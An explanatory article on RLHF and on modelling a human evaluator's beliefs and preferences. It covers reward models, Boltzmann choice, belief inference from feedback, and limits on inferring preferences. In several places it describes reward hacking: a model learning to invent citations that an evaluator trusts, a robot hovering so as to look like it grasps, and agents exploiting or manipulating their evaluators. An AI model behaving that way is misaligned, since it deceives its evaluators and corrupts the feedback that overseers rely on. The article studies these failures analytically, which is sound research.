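# Theory of mind in AI agents: modelling a human evaluator as an agent rather than a fixed reward function

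## How does an evaluator differ from a reward function?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. It matters for AI systems because developers train and test many of them on people's judgements. A person, called the *evaluator*, reads what the system wrote and decides how good it is, and that decision feeds into training. A system could manage with a simple model of the evaluator as a reward function, a fixed rule that turns answers into numbers. Or it could model the evaluator as an agent who has beliefs about what happened, wants something from the evaluation, and may check whether those beliefs are right.

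Most of the vocabulary comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The learner is an *agent*: it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *reward function* is the fixed rule that produces the number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many trials it settles on something like "on below 70, off above". In symbols, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

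$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The same state and action give the same number on the first trial and on the millionth.

Nobody can write down such a rule for a good answer to a medical question. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as two alternating phases. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts evaluators' judgements, and then train the agent using that model as the reward function.

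### From one judgement to a change in the weights

Suppose an evaluator, Maria, compares two answers about whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. Answer A cites three studies, one of which does not exist, while Answer B cites none and calls the evidence weak. Maria skims the titles of the studies, thinks they look solid, finds B evasive, and chooses A. She hesitates before choosing and thinks both answers are too long, but the form has no field for either.

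The dataset receives the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the standard training method assumes that people's choices follow from such scores by the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model starts by giving A 0.2 and B 0.5. The formula then puts the chance of Maria choosing A, as she did, at about 43%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.85, and a training step adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that training can change) so that A's score rises relative to B's. After many similar comparisons, the scores might be 1.5 and 0.4, which makes her choice 75% likely and lowers the loss to 0.29. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a choice between two terrible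 answers can have the same effect on training as a choice between two excellent ones.

Next comes the language model itself, the system that writes the answers. In RLHF it is the agent, the question is the state, and a whole answer usually counts as one action. Suppose it writes four new answers to a similar question and the reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with the top score going to one that cites studies. One of the methods that Lambert describes compares each score with the average of the other three. That puts the first answer 1.2 above its baseline and the last 0.67 below. The weights $\theta$ then move according to

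$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\Psi$ the advantage just computed. The gradient term is the direction that makes $y$ more probable, so a positive $\Psi$ makes that answer likelier in future and a negative one makes it rarer. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Maria's click, together with thousands of others, has now made the model a little more inclined to cite studies. Whether the studies exist entered the calculation nowhere.

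Some training replaces the single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted. One that Lambert prints, for a museum curator who wants ideas for an exhibition, has ten items, from a hard rule that the answer name exactly five artefacts to a looser principle about engaging language. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a language model judges whether each criterion $k$ holds ($g_k=1$) or not ($g_k=0$), and the reward is

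$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

In a rubric, a criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. Suppose a rubric has three criteria: answers the question (weight 4), cites sources (3) and contains padding (−3). If two answers both address the question, one with neither sources nor padding and one with both, each earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. A teacher would write quite different comments on the two, but they get the same reward in training.

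The *grader* is whatever assigns the score in practice: a person, a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a script that runs tests. In the example, Maria is the evaluator, and the grader is the reward model that the system trains against.

### What the number leaves out

Maria was wrong about what she was looking at, as people often are. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people rating chatbot answers over several rounds. They mostly read the answers literally in the first round. In the second, they paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging them, and they did not always object to answers that only looked valid. A reward function cannot make this kind of mistake because it has no beliefs about events separate from the state and action it receives. A reward model can predict people badly, but that is a different kind of error.

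The Bradley–Terry formula does leave room for error, but only as random noise. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, it can describe an unreliable labeller, one who sometimes picks the worse answer, and does so more often when the two are close. Maria's slip is of another kind. Everyone who trusts a tidy citation errs in the same direction, and the reward model fits the shared error as if it were a taste. (Working back from mistaken feedback to what the evaluator wanted is a problem of its own.)

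Evaluators also score for a purpose, which the score only partly expresses, so anyone who sees only the scores can misread them. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that pulled names out of tweets. All nine had a rule against hashtags in the output. One of them meant that "#Nike" should yield no name at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both ended up with the same code, which looked for the hash character and matched only the second person's grades. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The raters in *Plausibility as Failure* sometimes gave a good score next to a critical comment.

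Evaluators also change their minds. Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria in order to grade, but work out their criteria by grading, a pattern they call *criteria drift*. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of failure, and some went back and changed old grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It explains this as belief updating, but leaves open how much they were just reacting to those particular outputs. These changes don't fit naturally into reinforcement learning, which assumes a fixed reward for each state and action. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift, even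 during one long labelling session.

An evaluator can notice that people are exploiting a rule and change it, while a fixed reward function keeps applying the same rule. Suppose a teacher's marking scheme gives two marks for each quotation in an essay, up to ten marks. At first she follows it, and a student who thought of her as a reward function would predict that part of the mark exactly. Then the students work out the rule, and their next essays contain five quotations each, many of them irrelevant. A script that applied the scheme would still award ten marks. The teacher notices, looks up a quotation that seems too convenient and finds that the student invented it. She rewrites the scheme to count only quotations that support the argument, and marks the essays again. A fifth quotation may now lower a student's mark, because it makes her suspicious. Real teachers behave somewhat like this.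 Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructors updated their rubrics as they saw more assignments.

Mathematically, we can still describe the teacher as a fixed function if its inputs include the essay and everything she has read and concluded so far. But to predict a mark with that function, the student has to keep estimating what she has seen and what she makes of it, so the student still needs a model of her beliefs.

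The difference between an evaluator and a reward function is not simply the difference between a person and a machine. Developers can retrain a reward model on new labels, but the change then starts with the people who supplied those labels. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* reports that criteria drifted in language models as well as in its human participants. A language model that grades with search tools and instructions to investigate may count as an evaluator rather than a reward function.

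### Theory of mind and its uses

The classic test of theory of mind is whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do. In the version in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Murat believes that some chocolate is in a drawer. While he is away, Ayla moves it to a toy box. Children then have to say where Murat will look for it, and they begin to answer "in the drawer" at around four. The test works because Murat's belief differs from the chocolate's true location, so a child who tracks only the chocolate gives the wrong answer.

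A small change makes the test harder. Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, and she does not notice him. Where does Ayla think Murat will look? The answer is again the drawer, although Murat himself would now go to the toy box. Psychologists count such layers as orders of theory of mind, which *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates with thoughts about a newspaper on a table. For an evaluator they look like this:

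- **Zero order:** the third study does not exist.
- **First order:** she thinks the third study exists.
- **Second order:** she thinks that I think the third study exists.

Maria's second-order belief, her belief about what the system believed, matters once she discovers that the study is fake. She will see an error if she thinks the system believed the study was real, but if she thinks it knew the study was fake, she will see a lie and read its next answer differently.

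In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) argues that a model of someone's mind can explain why they act as they do, which pattern recognition cannot, and that it may help in rare situations where past behaviour is a poor guide. In the case of the essay marker, a hundred marked essays support the rule that quotations earn marks, but nothing in them predicts when she will change the scheme. A student might still anticipate the change by asking, "What would I do if I had just read thirty essays like these?" Psychologists call this simulation. The rival account, "theory-theory", holds that people reason from a stored theory of how minds work. Cuzzolin admits that it remains unclear how either would overcome a lack of evidence if theory of mind is itself built from observation.

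A system may be able to predict its evaluator without using the prediction when it chooses what to do, and if it does use the prediction, its purpose may be honest or dishonest. A student may know the teacher's weakness for quotations and ignore it. Another may see that the teacher has misread a paragraph and rewrite it more clearly. A third may invent a source the teacher is unlikely to look up. The last two use the same skill, *planning theory of mind*, which means finding out what someone believes or wants and then acting to change it in an intended way. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* mentions that children of about four who are hiding a toy begin to choose suitably between informative ploys and deceptive ones, such as wiping out tracks or laying false tracks, and that their choices fit thoughts of the form "she will think it is under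 the cup".

Bad behaviour is also weaker evidence of theory of mind than it looks. Kaufmann and colleagues list two worries that researchers have raised about RLHF: that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and that it may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. An agent can exploit errors without modelling the teacher. The language model in Maria's case may invent citations only because answers with citations scored well and the update made them more probable. This would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by means the designers did not intend. To tell whether the model has learned a habit or is modelling Maria's beliefs, an experimenter needs a case where the two would lead to different behaviour, as with the drawer and the toy box in Murat's case.

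Saying that a model "believes" or "wants" something describes how it functions and does not imply that it experiences anything. There is some evidence that models have beliefs in this sense. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 1,500 cases, with 500 cases each from screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder leave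 the philosophical question open, and their cases are all one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. There is less support for "wants", because they mostly gave the models goals in the prompt and checked whether the models acted on them.

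## What can an agent infer from an evaluator's feedback?

A reward model can learn from Maria's click that she preferred the answer with three citations, but not why. She may like citations for their own sake, or she may want accurate answers and wrongly believe that all three studies exist. Another invented study would give her what she wants in the first case but not in the second. To tell the two apart, an agent needs an account of how beliefs and preferences produce a judgement, so that it can infer them from the judgement she made.

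### Noisy choice

The standard account is the *Boltzmann model*, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options and to more or less reliable people. If $r(c)$ is the value of option $c$ to the person, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number $\beta$, known as the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the best one. Take two options worth 1 and 0. At $\beta=0$ the choice is a coin flip, at $\beta=1$ the better option wins 73% of the time, and at $\beta=3$ it wins 95% of the time.

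*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one of several justifications for the exponential. It considers a person who settles for an expected reward within some margin of the best. Many choice distributions fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumption about the person, is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. Other models of noisy choice are also plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which people always pick the option that looks best to them but the options' apparent values fluctuate.

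A learner can infer rewards from choices using Bayes' rule, $P(r\mid c)\propto P(c\mid r)\,P(r)$. Suppose it thinks a cited answer is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to Maria than an uncited one. Over ten comparisons, she picks the cited answer seven times. Each of those choices multiplies the odds that she likes citations by $e^{\beta}$, and each choice of the uncited answer divides them by $e^{\beta}$, so the odds end at $e^{4\beta}$ to 1. The same ten choices therefore make the learner 60% sure that she likes citations if $\beta=0.1$ and 98% sure if $\beta=1$, while $\beta=3$ gives odds of over 160,000 to 1.

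It is therefore risky to overestimate an evaluator's rationality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting $\beta$ too high is especially harmful, and that learners do better if they estimate it from the feedback, even when people's errors are systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases. When the learner knew the bias, irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. When it wrongly assumed a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta=10$, its estimates got much worse, and this mattered far more than which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to see. The learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Some of the harm may come from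 setting $\beta=10$, which leaves little room for error, rather than from the Boltzmann formula itself. Assuming that people never err is even worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that inference based on a model of perfectly optimal people is not robust to any departure from the model's assumptions, while inference based on the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds.

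Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue more broadly in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic, and that the usual models capture none of this. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice cannot but may still judge it well with the right interface. A doctor may check a medical system's information more carefully than most people check what a phone assistant tells them. People also learn about a system as they use it, and their energy and motivation change. Fitting one $\beta$ to everyone's feedback averages over this variation. Lindner and El-Assady offer eighteen research questions rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that simple models are popular because they make learning tractable.

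Later work has relaxed parts of the model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) allows for people who make the same mistake consistently, and it predicted human behaviour better than the standard model, though it left reward inference to future work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies $\beta$ so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. That would weaken the effect of Maria's click on training, but it wouldn't make the click evidence that she dislikes invented studies. To infer that dislike from the click, the learner has to consider what she believed.

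### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In *Bayesian inverse planning*, an observer starts with a model of how a sensible agent acts, given what it believes and wants, and uses that model to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its desires from its actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) proposed this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* as an account of how people understand one another.

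*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, use only two parking spots. When the student leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the corner, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it in the far spot, although the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

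The model reaches the same conclusion. For a single action $A$, let $S$ be the situation, $O$ what the agent sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ the agent's beliefs before and after seeing it, and $D$ the agent's desires. Then

$$\Pr(B_0,B_1,D,O,S\mid A)\propto \Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid O,B_0)\,\Pr(O\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

From right to left, the terms represent the observer's prior over situations, desires and initial beliefs; what the agent would see; what it would conclude from that; and how likely it would then be to take the action. The last term is the Boltzmann model again, except that the agent weighs options by their expected value *given those beliefs*.

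Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the student loves Mexican food or whether he expects the Mexican truck, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that the student would walk past the Korean truck with probability 0.9 if he both loves Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If the observer sees him walk past, the probability that both are true rises from 25% to 75%, so the observer learns about both his desire and his belief from one action.

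Baker and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which the agent always knows the true state of the world. It could not reproduce people's judgements because it could not represent a student who expects a truck that isn't there. Ordinary reward models have the same limitation, because they attach the evaluator's score to what the system actually produced, as if she had understood all of it. An observer who knew that Maria had read only the titles of the studies could consider it more likely that she had a false belief.

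The full calculation requires a lot of computation. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) inferred the goals and beliefs of a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes. Their model's ratings of sentences such as "the player thinks the key is in box 3" correlated highly with people's. The model checked every combination of goal, starting state and initial belief, with beliefs restricted to a coarse grid. Dividing three units of probability among six possible states already gives 56 possible beliefs. An evaluator who has just skimmed a thousand lines of code could hold any of a vastly larger number of beliefs.

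### Feedback on events the evaluator misread

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model the evaluator's beliefs about a manageable set of features instead of whole sequences of events. One of their motivating cases is an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

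Invented numbers can illustrate how much a learner could recover in such a case. A grasp is worth 1 to the evaluator, and hovering in front of the ball is worth 0. Both look the same from the front camera, and when she sees that picture, the evaluator believes with probability 0.8 that the robot grasped the ball. She therefore gives either one a score of 0.8. The robot can hover every time, or it can attempt a grasp. An attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails visibly and scores 0.

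| Behaviour | Average true value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | 0.8 |
| Attempt a grasp | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

A naive learner credits each score to what the robot actually did, so it hovers. (Under partial observation, the same gap can reward an agent for actively misleading its evaluator.)

Lang and Forré describe the evaluator with two lists of numbers for each episode. Let $\xi$ be the *trajectory*, the complete sequence of states and actions, and let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present. Let $o$ be what the evaluator observes, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly she *believes* each feature is present. Her values are a third list, $R$. The true return and the judged return are then

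$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle,\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the lists item by item and add up". With the features "grasp" and "hover", a hovering hand has $\lambda=(0,1)$, the front view has $\epsilon=(0.8,0.2)$, and $R$ is $(1,0)$. The true return of hovering is 0 and the judged return is 0.8.

A belief-aware learner knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ and sees the scores, but it has to work out $R=(g,h)$. The front camera gives it one equation:

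$$0.8g+0.2h=0.8.$$

The right answer, $g=1$ and $h=0$, satisfies it, but so do $g=0.9$ and $h=0.4$, and $g=h=0.8$, which is what the naive learner concluded. For any solution with $h$ above about 0.52, hovering still looks better than attempting a grasp. Knowing precisely what the evaluator believes is therefore not enough to identify the right answer.

A side camera would show the gap between hand and ball, so the evaluator would see that the hand is hovering and score it 0. Then $h=0$ and therefore $g=1$, and the learner attempts the grasp. A single side view is enough in this noiseless example. A naive learner would average the side-view scores with the misleading front-view scores, and would keep hovering until the side camera covered more than about 35% of episodes.

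The general result has the same form. Write $\mathcal E$ for the map from possible values $R$ to the scores they would produce on every observation, and $\Lambda$ for the map from $R$ to true returns. $\mathcal V$ is the set of values that the learner considers possible in advance. Lang and Forré prove that what remains undetermined, the *ambiguity*, is

$$\mathrm{Amb}=\Lambda(\ker\mathcal E\cap\mathcal V).$$

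The kernel, $\ker\mathcal E$, contains the changes to $R$ that leave every score unchanged. With only the front camera, these are the multiples of $(1,-4)$. Raising the value of a grasp by 1 and lowering the value of hovering by 4 changes the picture's score by $0.8-0.8=0$. Such changes matter only if they alter the true return of something the agent could do. If none does, the ambiguity is zero and the belief model is *complete*.

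Completeness holds if every real combination of features $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the beliefs $\epsilon(o)$ that the evaluator forms. With both cameras, the features of a grasp are $(1,0)=1.25\times(0.8,0.2)-0.25\times(0,1)$. Applying the same weights to the scores gives $1.25\times0.8-0.25\times0=1$, so the learner has found the value of a grasp even though the evaluator was never sure she saw one.

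Prior knowledge can replace the extra camera. If the learner already knew that hovering was worthless, $\mathcal V$ would contain only lists of the form $(g,0)$, and the front view would be enough to determine $g$.

In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator grades computer code and overlooks a security hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores are equally compatible with hating security holes and with loving them, and a learner may end up rewarding holes. If the learner also has her score for one program in which she does notice a hole, it can infer how she feels about holes in general, even though she still misses the first one. Evaluators therefore don't have to get everything right, or even come close, but they must at least sometimes recognise each kind of fault that matters, and the work of very capable systems may contain some faults that nobody recognises.

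The work is theoretical, with small constructed examples and no experiments. It assumes that the evaluator's values add up over features and that she can report the judged return as a number. So far, it also assumes that the learner knows her belief model exactly.

### A substitute for the true belief model

Nobody has a list of the features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model could replace the true one. They answer that the substitute must *cover* the true model, meaning that whatever the evaluator's values, it can reproduce both her true returns and her judged returns. If the substitute is also complete, then any values that explain her scores under it give the correct true returns. More flexible substitutes are more likely to cover the true model, but a covering model can have more ambiguity than the model it covers, and never has less.

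In one example, an evaluator watches a hand and a button in a two-by-two grid. She looks from below, so she can't always tell where things are, but she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A learner can recover her values even if it treats every position as a separate feature, which is not how she thinks, as long as it requires mirror-image positions to have equal value. Without that requirement, it could suppose that she likes a press in one position and dislikes the same press in the mirror-image position. These two values would cancel in every observation, so no amount of feedback would rule this out.

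For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as a language model:

1. Give the network the full record of what happened and use its internal activations as the real features, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$.
2. Give the network, or an adapted version of it, only what the evaluator saw, and use those activations as the believed features, $\hat\epsilon(o)$.
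3. Find one list of weights that turns the believed features into the evaluator's scores.
4. Apply the same weights to the real features to estimate the true return.

In the grasping case, the network would receive only the camera images while it learned to predict scores, and afterwards it would also receive the positions of the hand and the ball. Ordinary RLHF can give the reward model the full record from the start, so it learns to give high scores to positions the evaluator never saw. The proposal would still need a side camera, because the feedback has to contain the missing information.

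The second step is the hardest. If the evaluator only lacks information, as with the camera, the unmodified network may be good enough. If she lacks skill, the network will detect flaws that she misses, and its activations will no longer match her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and say it is unclear whether a model that imitates a person in its writing also imitates them in its activations. Their hope that the features will match rests on research with *sparse autoencoders*, tools that translate a network's activations into concepts people can interpret. But the guarantee requires an exact linear translation from the network's features to the evaluator's. When evaluators compare outputs instead of scoring them,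 the learner can recover scores only up to an unknown constant, and with ordinary activations the guarantee no longer holds.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator can see everything that happened and still judge it by what she expects to happen next. Suppose she compares two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. If she prefers the inland road, she may care a lot about safety, or she may just doubt that this car can stay on the cliff road.

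Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build such doubts into the preference formula. The simplest models compare the rewards collected within each clip. A newer kind compares how good the agent's decisions were, on the assumption that it will act optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow:

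$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)+\exp\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}.$$

Here $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the preferred and rejected clips, $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *advantage*, or how much better action $a$ is than what policy $\pi$ would do on average in state $s$.

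The best belief for a labeller to hold is, by their definition, the one whose preferences lead training to the best policy it can reach. For an agent that will never drive well, this is usually not a belief in perfect driving. Suppose the labeller's estimate of one action's long-run value differs from that ideal by $\delta$. Then the expected return of the trained policy, $J$, falls by at most

$$J_{\text{ideal}}-J_{\text{trained}}\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

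The mistake can switch the agent to a worse action in one state, losing at most $\delta$ per visit. In the worst case the agent is in that state at every step, and the discounted losses $\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots$ add up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 1 can cause a total loss of up to 10. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single steps, a separate table entry for every state, and training that satisfies every preference. It also assumes that the ideal belief matches the action values of the ideal trained policy. In a neural network, a mistake about one state can change behaviour in others, so the bound no longer applies.

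Dandekar and colleagues then simulated agents in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. Each agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the simulated labeller had a belief about that rate. The average returns after training include these:

| Share of random moves | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller assumes no random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Labeller knows the true share | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |

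Labellers who assumed perfect control taught the agents with poorer control to walk too close to the cliffs. At 10%, though, the labeller who wrongly assumed perfect control got the better result, so accurate beliefs helped only in part of the range.

Their study with people used a driving simulator. Participants saw a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely. The group with no video did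 not differ significantly from either of the others.

The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate the replies, which were less favourable after the crash video. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. The study shows that beliefs about an agent can shift preferences, but it doesn't show how much harm this does in practice, because no system was trained on the participants' choices.

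A learner that ignores these beliefs could mistake the evaluator's distrust for a preference for slow driving, and keep driving slowly after it had become good at overtaking. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they judge it. They warn that showing hand-picked clips instead would be manipulation.

### Preferences and irrationality

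The learners so far could infer the evaluator's preferences because they started with a model of how she makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer both the preferences and the mistakes from behaviour alone, even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. The trouble is that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ anyway. If Maria always picks answers with citations, here are four descriptions of her:

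- She likes citations and picks what she likes.
- She hates citations and always picks what she hates.
- She doesn't care about anything and picks citations out of habit.
- She wants accurate answers and trusts tidy citations too much.

All four always predict the same clicks, so more data won't help distinguish them. Asking Maria won't help either, because her reply is also behaviour. If she always acts against her wishes, she would also misreport them.

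Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair of reward and planner. A program for any of the first three descriptions needs only Maria's policy and a few extra lines. A program for the fourth has to specify what she wants and, separately, how her judgement goes wrong, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the fourth also gives a description about as short as the original. These claims are partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language that favours the right answer. The result that any reward function fits does not depend on these claims.

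This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones in inferring rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the person wants most, and some other uncertainties disappear once the learner has watched a person act optimally in enough environments. Here, the learner may have the sign of the reward wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy it follows, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

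A learner could stop trying to infer Maria's preferences and only predict what she will do. While her circumstances stay the same, all four descriptions predict her behaviour equally well. If she gets a tool that flags invented studies, their predictions differ, because she would welcome the tool only if she wants accuracy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming the agent acts on a model of the world.

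Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need *normative assumptions*, claims about people's rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. They are fairly hopeful about finding some, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree. This means people must already share such assumptions.

The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ assumes something about the planner, since it rules out that Maria always picks what she hates. It also rules out that she trusts citations too much, unless the learner models her beliefs too, as Lang and Forré do. Their belief function is also an assumption about the planner. In the grasping example, suppose the learner doesn't know how strongly the evaluator believes in the grasp. With two cameras, it can infer that hovering is worth 0 and a grasp is worth at least 0.8, which is enough to choose the right behaviour.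 But if she might be scoring against her own wishes, a grasp could be worth −1, and the robot should hover instead.

Other assumptions concern the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that a learner can identify rewards exactly if it knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. That policy gives the learner a reference point for measuring other rewards, as the worthless hover did for the robot.

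Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that the person is still learning and that the mistakes fade. They prove guarantees for some versions of this assumption and impossibility results for others. The assumption suits someone getting used to a new task, but Maria's trust in citations may never fade if nobody tells her which studies were fake. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) raises a problem with detecting confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. A biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another where the rewards are on a different scale, so a passive observer can't tell them apart.

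An agent could instead intervene by telling Maria that the third study doesn't exist and asking her to choose again. If she switches to the other answer, she probably cares about accuracy, provided she isn't acting against her own wishes and isn't choosing her reply to influence what the agent learns.

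## How should an agent act when the evaluator reasons about it?

If Maria knows that a system learns from her clicks, she may use them to teach it. She might reject an answer she quite likes because it is too long, hoping that the next ones will be shorter. The system will misread this rejection if it treats every click as a plain report of her taste. But if it assumes that every click is meant to teach, it will misread the ones she makes without thinking about the system.

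### The assistance game

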